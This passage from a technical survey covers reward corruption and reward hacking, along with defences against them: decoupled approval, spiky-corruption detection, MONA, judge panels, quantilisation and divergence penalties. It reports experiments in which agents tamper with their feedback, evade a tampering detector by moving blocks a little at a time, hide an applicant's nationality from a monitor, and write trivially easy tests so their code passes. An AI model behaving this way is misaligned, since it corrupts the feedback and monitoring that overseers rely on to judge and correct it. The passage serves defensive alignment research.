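It remains to show that the learner can collect all the readings, and a random walk is enough for this. Let $D$ be the largest expected travel time between two states when the learner takes the best route. By Markov's inequality, the best route to any given state takes at most $2D$ steps with probability at least one half. A random walk makes the same choices as that route for $2D$ steps with probability $1/|\mathcal A|^{2D}$, so it reaches every state eventually. On each visit it gets the reading it needs with probability $1/|\mathcal S|$.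 Adding up the waiting times for all pairs of states gives the bound

$$N=4D\,|\mathcal A|^{2D}\,|\mathcal S|^3.$$

On a board of 25 squares with four moves, where the longest trip takes 8 steps, $N$ is about $2\times10^{15}$. A learner that planned its route would need far fewer steps, but the theorem only requires the number to be finite.

A majority vote alone needs $2q+1$ readings. With only $2q$, half could be 0 and half 1, and the learner couldn't tell which half to believe. Everitt and colleagues note that a learner can need somewhat fewer readings if it works out which states are corrupt and ignores them. For instance, if $q=1$ and some state gives a reading that conflicts with a safe one, the learner can trust all the other states.

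In the earlier example with a hundred risky states, two of them corrupt, it would be enough to make each state's reward observable from five places. Then at least three of the five readings of state 100 would be correct, and the learner would find out if the state was really worth 0.01.

Theorem 20 turns this into a result about regret. Under the same conditions, the average regret of the CR agent, which maximises the true reward it expects, goes to zero. The proof compares it with a policy that first explores until it knows the true rewards and then runs UCRL2, a standard algorithm for ordinary MDPs. For some constant $c$, the regret of this two-stage policy is at most

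$$B(t)=N+cD|\mathcal S|\sqrt{t|\mathcal A|\log t}+\sqrt t,$$

which is sublinear. The CR agent minimises its expected regret under its prior, so this expected regret is also at most $B(t)$. If the prior gives the actual world a probability of $p$, the agent's regret in that world can be at most $B(t)/p$. This is still sublinear, although the bound is a thousand times larger for a world that the agent initially considered a one-in-a-thousand possibility. The same agent lost 0.99 per step in Theorem 16. Its goal and its reasoning have not changed, only its feedback.

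### Demonstrations, stories and evaluations

Everitt and colleagues use Theorem 19 to compare several ways of teaching an agent what people want. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the theorem's condition only when there is no corruption, because the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person who knows the true reward acts alongside the agent, and the agent infers the reward from the person's choices. Each choice gives evidence about the rewards of states the person could reach within a few steps. The agent can therefore learn about a given state's reward from only a few states, perhaps too few for a majority vote.

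One example has two states. The agent can go to either state, or it can wait and let the person's action affect what happens next. Whenever it waits in state 2, it sees the person try to stay there, and half the time the two of them end up in state 1. The person may want to stay in state 2 and succeed only half the time, or may want to reach state 1 and succeed half the time while the agent's sensors misread the action in state 2. Both explanations predict the same observations, and state 1 provides no evidence because the person's action has no effect there. An agent that thinks misreading is less likely stays in state 2 forever. If the person wanted state 1, the agent's regret is as large as possible.

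Some researchers had argued that CIRL agents are immune to reward corruption because they use observations only as evidence and have no incentive to corrupt them. The example refutes this, but it is much more contrived than the shower example, and Everitt and colleagues allow that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary agents.

They view stories more favourably. A story can describe any state, and an agent can hear stories in many states, so more than $2q$ readings of each state seem achievable. If the agent hears only stories about its own greatness in one state, that is one corrupt state, and readings from the others outnumber it. Supervised evaluation can meet the other condition. If a person carefully evaluates various situations while the robot is in the laboratory, the robot learns about the shower from a safe state.

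These favourable conclusions apply to sensory corruption, where the error depends on where the agent is. But a culture's stories may all share a bias, or a supervisor may misjudge the shower from the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues say that handling such errors requires different assumptions, and recommend that agents combine several sources of evidence.

### Decoupled approval

Feedback about randomly drawn states is inefficient, since much of it concerns states that a competent agent would never visit. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use feedback about the agent's current state instead, but about a different action from the one it takes. The feedback is approval, a supervisor's score for an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The agent therefore only has to maximise its next score.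 Each training step works as follows:

1. In state $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ from its policy. It then independently draws a second action $k$, called the query, from the same policy.
2. The agent carries out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$. It does not carry out $k$.
3. The supervisor gives $k$ a score of $\delta(s,k)$. If $a$ tampered with the feedback, the agent receives an altered score.
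4. The agent adjusts the probability of $k$ according to the score it received.

Ordinary approval learning is the same except that $k=a$, so the agent always asks about the action it has just taken.

Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds an amount $c_{s'}$ to the score, which depends on the new state but not on the query. Pressing a button that raises every score by 10 would be an example. A policy-gradient method multiplies the received score by $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$, the direction in which the policy's parameters have to move to make $k$ more likely. The expected update is

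$$E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=E\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+E[c_{s'}]\;E\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last term splits into a product because $s'$ depends on $a$, and $a$ is independent of $k$. The second factor of the product is zero, since the probabilities of all the actions always sum to 1:

$$E\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\sum_k\pi(k\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)=\nabla\sum_k\pi(k\mid s)=\nabla 1=0.$$

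The corruption therefore drops out, and the expected update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval. Policy-gradient methods often subtract a baseline, such as an average reward, to reduce noise, and a baseline that does not depend on the scored action drops out of the expected gradient for the same reason. When $k=a$, the corruption and the gradient depend on the same action, so the expectation of their product does not factor and the corruption remains in the expected update.

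A small example from the paper's appendix has two actions. Working has a true approval of 1, while tampering has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the score that the agent receives next. In ordinary approval learning, the agent receives 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval and a policy that tampers half the time, queries about either action get an extra 5 on average. A query about working averages 6 and a query about tampering averages 5, so working still scores 1 higher. Individual scores still differ by 10 depending on which action the agent took, which makes learning noisier.

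Uesato and colleagues trained agents on this example 100 times from random starting values. With policy gradients, the decoupled agent preferred working for more than 80 percent of the training steps in 95 runs, and the ordinary approval agent did so in none. Q-learning needed a further correction, because the query and the action are independent only for a given policy, and the policy changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers more and asks about tampering more, so high scores tend to coincide with queries about tampering. The correction weights each update in inverse proportion to the probability of the query. With it, the Q-learning agent preferred working by the same measure in 98 percent of runs, compared with 15 percent without it.

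The larger experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world where feedback takes physical form. The distance between two blocks encodes each score, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The team counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

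| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

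Tampering offered no benefit to the agent with access to the true reward, so its 6 percent tampering rate probably reflects accidental collisions with the blocks. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate. Most of the improvement in return came from switching to approval. With policy gradients, adding decoupling raised the return by only 0.3, which is within the variation between the two training runs behind each result. The ordinary approval agents tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, because maximising the next score gives a learner no incentive to seek out the blocks. Decoupling should matter more in tasks where the best route leads past an opportunity to tamper.

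The tampering detector is a useful comparison because it worked very well at first. When the agent had not trained against it, the detector fired in 98 percent of episodes and missed no tampering. The agent that trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

The approval scores in these experiments came from a network trained on the true reward, so the supervisor was close to ideal. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises only the scores for queries about that same action. Suppose the true reward is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and that tampering adds 10 to the scores for queries about tampering but nothing to those for queries about working. If the policy tampers with probability $p$, a query about tampering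 scores $10p$ on average, because the bonus applies only when the agent has also just tampered. A query about working scores 1. Training therefore discourages tampering when $p$ is below 0.1 and encourages it when $p$ is above 0.1, so decoupling helps here only if the agent rarely tampers to begin with. Uesato and colleagues suggest that guarantees may be possible under such a condition, but do not prove any.

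### Spiky corruption

A learner that can observe each reward from only one place may still be able to compare it with the rewards of neighbouring states. If the robot's reading is ordinary everywhere else in the bathroom but jumps to the maximum in the shower, the jump suggests that the shower reading is corrupt. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that is based on this comparison and needs no decoupled feedback.

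They assume that the designer can supply a distance $d$ between states such that true rewards change only gradually:

$$|R(x)-R(y)|\le d(x,y).$$

Two observed rewards conflict if they differ by more than the distance between their states. The corruption is spiky if every corrupt state has more conflicts with the uncorrupted states than any uncorrupted state has with all states. The learner can count the conflicts or add up their sizes. The algorithm sorts the states by their conflicts, highest first, and removes them in that order until it reaches a state that has no conflicts with those that remain. This finds exactly the corrupt states, because they all come first in the order, each of them conflicts with some uncorrupted state, and no conflicts are left once they are removed.

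One of their test boards has 25 squares, and the true reward falls from 10 at the goal in one corner to 6 along the far edges. Two other corners are corrupted and show a reward of 11 instead of their true 6. If distance is the number of moves between squares, each corrupted corner conflicts with eight uncorrupted squares. An uncorrupted square can conflict only with these two corners, so it has at most two conflicts.

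The neighbours also limit what a corrupt square can really be worth. For a corrupt state $x$, the true reward lies between

$$\mathrm{lb}(x)=\max_y\,[R(y)-d(x,y)]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ub}(x)=\min_y\,[R(y)+d(x,y)],$$

where $y$ ranges over the uncorrupted states. In the corners that read 11, the true reward must be between 6 and 7. Mancuso and colleagues prove that if a learner uses the upper limits as its rewards and finds an optimal policy for them, its expected regret is at most the largest expected total of $\mathrm{ub}(x)-\mathrm{lb}(x)$ that such a policy can accumulate over the states it visits. Uncorrupted states add nothing to this total, and each visit to one of the corners adds 1. The bound can be very loose in other environments. The authors suggest that it may be more useful for deciding which state to ask a supervisor about.

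Using the lower limits gives a stronger result under a stronger condition. If some truly optimal policy never visits a corrupt state, every policy that is optimal for the lower limits is also truly optimal. The lower limits don't change the return of the policy that avoids corrupt states, and they can't raise the return of any other.

In the experiment, PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, learned to go straight to one of the corrupt corners, with an average observed return of 73 and a true return of 48. When it used the lower limits instead, it reached the optimal true return of 64 but needed 57,000 episodes, compared with about 31,000 for PPO using the true reward. On a second board, the best route had to pass through a corrupt square, which breaks the condition for the optimality result. The method still reached 64 but needed about twice as many episodes as PPO using the true reward.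 Because the method looked for conflicts only within batches of recent runs, it needed an even stronger assumption than the one above, that corrupt states stand out within every run.

How well the method works depends heavily on the distance, which the designer has to choose without knowing the true rewards. The method also misses corruption that doesn't cause sharp jumps in the observed reward. If the observed reward rose gradually from the racecourse towards the lagoon, no neighbouring readings would conflict and the algorithm would not detect the corruption.

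### Errors that are the same from everywhere

A language-model verifier usually computes its score from the text of the prompt and the response. If it accepts any wrong response containing a certain odd word, it will do so wherever the check runs and whatever the model has just done. Every state is then corrupt in the sense of Theorem 19, and no number of readings is enough. Decoupled approval also fails, because the error depends on the queried response and so remains in the gradient in full. Comparing similar responses might catch the odd word, since deleting it changes the score of an otherwise identical response. But in mathematics a single digit can separate a right answer from a wrong one, so similar wording doesn't reliably indicate similar true reward.

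Decoupling fits better when the model can interfere with its own grading. Gupta and Joshi list a model's access to its verifier as one of four ways that errors get into training, along with wrong reference answers, faulty answer extraction and mistakes in the checker. If a model's code could overwrite the tests, the designers can copy its answer into a fresh environment and run the tests there, which makes that environment a safe state. This doesn't help when the tests miss a bug, because they will also miss it in the fresh environment.

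MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) applies a related idea to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address plans in which an early action makes a later evaluation unreliable. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the early action credit for the inflated score that follows, whereas MONA gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The overseer therefore judges later states from an earlier one, before the agent can corrupt the feedback there. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a causal model of the two methods, that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, but a MONA agent only the present ones.

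In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned a reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its observed reward was lower but its code did much better on the good tests. In another experiment, the model decided on loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for mentions of the applicant's nationality. The model learned to encode the nationality in a form the monitor missed under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

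MONA does not draw a separate query, so it is closer to Uesato and colleagues' ordinary approval agents than to their decoupled ones. An action that immediately misleads the overseer is still rewarded, so MONA cannot prevent a chatbot from learning to flatter its users. The forecast also must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues let it do so, the multi-step exploits came back. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it also stops a model from learning good strategies that its overseer would not have foreseen.

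Good forecasts are also hard to get. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces MONA's advantage on a grid where the agent can block the camera that monitors it. When it replaces the ideal overseer with approval learned from data, the agents become less capable.

### Whether several graders make separate mistakes

Designers can have several models grade a response instead of checking it from several places. A majority vote works if fewer than half of the graders are wrong about each response. Theorem 19 does not require their errors to be independent, but independence is the usual reason to expect few graders to be wrong at the same time.

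Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this on nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Each model was wrong on between 28 and 36 percent of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, apart from the effect of some pairs being harder than others, the panel's vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel could be wrong only if at least five of the nine models were wrong, so the majority-vote condition failed on at least 28 percent of the pairs.

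Kohli summarises the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If the errors of $k$ graders have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent graders. With $k=9$ and $\bar\phi=0.391$, this gives $9/4.128\approx2.2$. However many graders join, the number cannot exceed $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. Using models from different companies hardly helps, since the average correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one, leaving aside one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than a plain vote on another.

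Annotators disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. That cannot explain all of them, because the nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent graders on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with fixed correct answers. Their vote there was still right 92.7 percent of the time, so graders with highly correlated errors can be accurate.

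Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. They averaged 92 percent accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. Ten judges built from five weaker open-weight models had an error correlation of about 0.2 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders.

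Adding judges with more independent errors helps a panel only if those judges are accurate enough. The errors of strong and weak models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, so adding five weak judges to a panel of six strong ones raised the effective number of independent graders from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's vote was right only 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong models alone. On a second dataset, where the strong models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 percent against 68.0.

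Both studies used fixed sets of responses. Gupta and Joshi report that none of the methods for combining judges in their survey had been tested in reinforcement learning, where the verdicts change how the model responds. A model trained on the majority vote of nine judges earns the full reward for a response that fools five of them, but gains nothing from fooling only one. Training would therefore push it towards the errors that the judges share.

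## Quantilisation and KL penalties as limits on optimisation

A learner with only one flawed score can still stop short of maximising it. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20 percent more than human players. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect that an agent that accepted a score about a fifth lower could have picked at random from a large range of winning policies. They call this quantilisation, an idea from a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor. Language-model training usually limits optimisation with a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from a reference model.

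### The quantilising agent

The quantilising agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with observed reward at least a threshold $\delta$, goes there and stays. Theorem 23 bounds its regret when at most $q$ of the $|\mathcal S|$ states are corrupt and the environment is easy in the sense of Theorem 16. Unrestrained agents lost nearly all the available reward in the setting of Theorem 16.

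Let $k$ be the number of states at or above the threshold. At most $q$ of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth 0. The others are worth at least $\delta$ each, so the agent earns at least $\delta(1-q/k)$ per step on average. In an easy environment, at most a share $\delta$ of the states are worth less than $\delta$, so $k$ is at least $(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|$. The best policy earns at most 1 per step, and the long-run regret per step is therefore at most

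$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|}\right).$$

A higher threshold makes the uncorrupted states in the draw better but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-\delta)^2=q/|\mathcal S|$. The best threshold is therefore $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, and the bound becomes

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\right)^2.$$

The proof does not address the fact that the easy-environment condition concerns true rewards, while the agent selects states by observed rewards. Corruption could therefore make good states look bad and shrink the set the agent draws from. The bound still holds, because a corrupt state can either make a good reward look bad or make a bad one look good, and the second does more damage.

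The bound is about 0.06 when 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, 0.19 when 1 percent are, and 0.53 when 10 percent are. Because the bound depends on the square root of the corrupt fraction, reducing that fraction a hundredfold, from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, reduces the bound only about ninefold.

In the earlier example with a hundred states, two of them corrupt, the best threshold is 0.86, so states 86 to 100 qualify. The bound is 0.26. If states 1 and 100 have swapped rewards, the agent lands in state 100 one time in fifteen. It loses 0.14 per step on average, compared with 0.99 for an agent that always heads for state 100.

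Random choice helps when errors are badly placed. If an agent always settles in the same state, a single badly placed error can ruin it, but no single error can do that to an agent that draws from fifteen states. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is slow on certain input orders, which programmers can guard against by shuffling the input first. If errors fell at random, the extra randomness would gain nothing. When all hundred readings are correct, the quantilising agent does worse than a maximiser, losing 0.07 per step while the maximiser loses nothing.

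Randomising over states can protect an agent from corrupt rewards better than randomising over actions. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes one at random. A softmax learner picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated value. In Example 24, one action leads to an uncorrupted state, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Suppose the uncorrupted state has a reward of 0.99 and there are a hundred actions. A uniformly random action then leads to the corrupt state 99 percent of the time, and both methods choose that state even more often because its observed reward is slightly higher, so they lose close to 0.99 per step. The quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two states instead of among the hundred actions, so it loses only about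 0.5.

### The general version and the gridworld tests

Few real tasks let an agent collect high rewards by standing still. The obvious extension is to choose at random among high-scoring policies, but this brings back the problem in Example 24, because many of those policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state.

The general version therefore accounts for which states each policy's reward comes from. If a policy spends a fraction $d(s)$ of its time in state $s$, that state contributes $d(s)\hat R(s)$ to its average observed reward. A set of $m$ states supports the policy at level $\delta$ if each of them contributes at least $\delta/m$. For example, a policy might loop through four states, two with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. The two rewarding states contribute 1/4 each, so together they support the policy at level 1/2.

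The agent looks for non-overlapping supporting sets that together cover as many states as possible. It draws a state at random from these sets and follows the policy that the state's set supports. Theorem 28 bounds its regret by $1-\delta(1-q/k)$, where $k$ is now the total number of states in the sets. The theorem requires every policy to settle into a long-run pattern of state visits that does not depend on the starting state.

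Everitt and colleagues call this agent unsuitable for practical use. It has to estimate the value of every policy, and a board of 25 squares with five actions has $5^{25}$, or about $3\times10^{17}$, deterministic policies. Choosing the best collection of sets is also computationally hard. The bound is weak in tasks where the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards, because each rewarding state then contributes little and supporting sets exist only for $\delta$ near 0.

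The simple agent was tested on the board where Q-learning got stuck on a worthless corrupt square. The board had one, two or four good squares worth 0.9, and its empty squares were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last row gives the calculated reward for an agent that chooses evenly among the good squares and the corrupt one.

| Agent | 1 good square | 2 good squares | 4 good squares |
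|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four good squares, the results are close to what an even choice among the selected squares would give. Individual runs can fall far below the average, because an agent that draws the corrupt square stays there and earns nothing for the rest of the run. With one good square, all three thresholds select the same two squares, so they should give the same result, yet the true reward falls from 0.38 to 0.05 as the threshold rises. That difference is far too large to be chance over 100 runs, which suggests that the agent in the experiment did not choose evenly.

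### What a KL penalty allows

A language model has too many possible responses to list and choose from evenly. The natural equivalent of quantilisation is to draw responses from the reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and keep only the top-scoring share $p$. No response then becomes more than $1/p$ times as likely as it was. A KL penalty instead limits an average:

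$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model. Training maximises the expected observed reward minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

Keeping only the top 1 percent of responses gives a KL divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A much more lopsided change can have a smaller KL divergence. If a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 1 percent, that response becomes 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats.

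*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can be useless. The paper models the observed reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ax}$ with $a>0$. If the observed reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon>0$, some policy has an average observed reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference model below $\epsilon$.

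To construct such a policy, suppose that the error is independent of the true reward and exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t\ge1$. The policy copies the reference model but raises the total probability of responses with an error above $t$ to $10/t$. These responses have an average error of $1.5t$, so they add about $10/t\times1.5t=15$ to the observed reward. The last column gives the largest rise that the same KL divergence would allow if the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

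| Threshold $t$ | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Rise in observed reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest rise with normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-2}$ | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| $10^9$ | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 15 | 0.0000004 | 0.0009 |

The true reward does not change, because responses with huge errors are on average no better or worse than others. Raising the probability to $t^{-0.8}$ instead makes the observed reward grow without limit while the KL divergence still shrinks to zero.

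Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are independent of the true reward. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

Since the observed reward is a sum, the exponential splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. When the two are independent, the error's factor doesn't change the distribution of true rewards, so the true reward improves as much as it would without error. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta=0.5$, each mean rises by 2, so half of the gain in observed reward comes from the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, it grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

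Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters as much as how heavy its tail is. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for responses whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But the highest scores almost always belong to mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores does not make the average true reward grow without limit. It approaches 1, because the better of these mediocre responses need less error to reach a given score. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give the limit as 0.

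El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and gives an example in which worse responses tend to have larger errors. In this example, a response with an error of 100 has an expected true reward of 0.02, compared with an average of 1, and maximising the score drives the true reward to its minimum.

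Kwa and colleagues also study a learner that draws at random from responses scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true reward falls back to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. The quantilising agent's guarantee avoids this result because it rests on the assumption that corrupt states are few compared with good ones.

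### Measurements of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but a sensible reference model would not write anything like those sequences.

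A search for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead produce only the highest-scoring one in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary responses.

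These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but do not establish it, because a search covers only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences and the team measured observed rewards, not errors. They point out that true reward fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments, which light-tailed independent errors cannot explain. Their preferred explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward. Even if the errors are heavy-tailed, the theorem only proves that a bad policy with a high score exists, and whether training reaches it depends on the training process.

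A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 cannot have heavy-tailed errors, so the theorem does not apply to RLVR. Here the penalty mainly affects the mix of accepted responses. The verifier in the earlier example accepts any wrong response containing an odd word. Suppose the reference model is right 25 percent of the time on a prompt, and another 0.75 percent of its responses are wrong but contain the word. The optimal penalised policy multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so about 97 percent of what the verifier accepts is still right, however small $\beta$ is. Without a penalty, a policy that writes only odd-word responses is also optimal.

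### A guarantee from the chi-squared divergence

The KL divergence charges for the logarithm of how much likelier a response has become. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose charging for the ratio itself, with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right].$$

For the three policies built from heavy-tailed errors, this is about $10^5$, $10^8$ and $10^{11}$. It rises as their KL divergence shrinks.

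Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the observed reward has a correlation of $r>0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good measure of short commutes as long as people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block a motorway's on-ramp, which kept the motorway moving but left the cars on the ramp stuck. They call it reward hacking when optimising the observed reward leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy.

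Let $\hat\Delta$ be the rise in observed reward over the reference policy and $\Delta$ the rise in true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Provided the new policy never does anything the reference policy would never do,

$$\Delta\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\hat\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof splits the standardised observed reward into $r$ times the standardised true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching policies can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any rise in observed reward beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

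On the same prompt, the odd-word verifier has a correlation of 0.98 with the truth. The table compares a policy that gives only right responses with one that gives only wrong responses containing the word. Each policy keeps the reference model's relative proportions among the responses it gives. Both earn an observed reward of 1, a rise of 1.70 standard deviations.

| | Only right responses | Only odd-word responses |
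|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.39 | 4.89 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 3 | 132 |
| Lower bound on $\Delta$ | 1.38 | −0.58 |
| Actual $\Delta$ | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The bound is nearly exact for the bad policy and certifies the good one without using true rewards from either. The designer still has to know $r$ to use the bound, which requires true rewards for some of the reference model's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues also acknowledge that maximising the bound can fail to improve on the reference model at all.

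In tasks with many steps, the guarantee depends on how often the policies visit each state and take each action there, while a standard KL penalty compares only their action choices. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action choices cannot in general give a guarantee like theirs. When the task is a single response to a prompt, penalties on action choices and on state-action frequencies are the same.

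The experiments covered five environments, including the gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes and can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. For the language model, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better throughout.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
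|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Observed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | as above | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

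Having some penalty matters most. Penalising visits instead of actions made another large difference for glucose, but changing from KL to chi-squared made little difference outside the tomato gridworld. For the language model, the difference was 0.13, which is less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who cannot see the true reward would have trouble finding.

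Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation and train against it. This leads to a stronger bound:

$$\Delta\ \ge\ r\hat\Delta-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\hat\Delta^2}.$$

It raises the guarantee for the policy that gives only correct responses from 1.38 to 1.60. In their experiments, agents trained this way consistently had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Neither bound covers behaviour that the reference policy never shows, because the correlation does not measure it.

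### Best-of-n sampling

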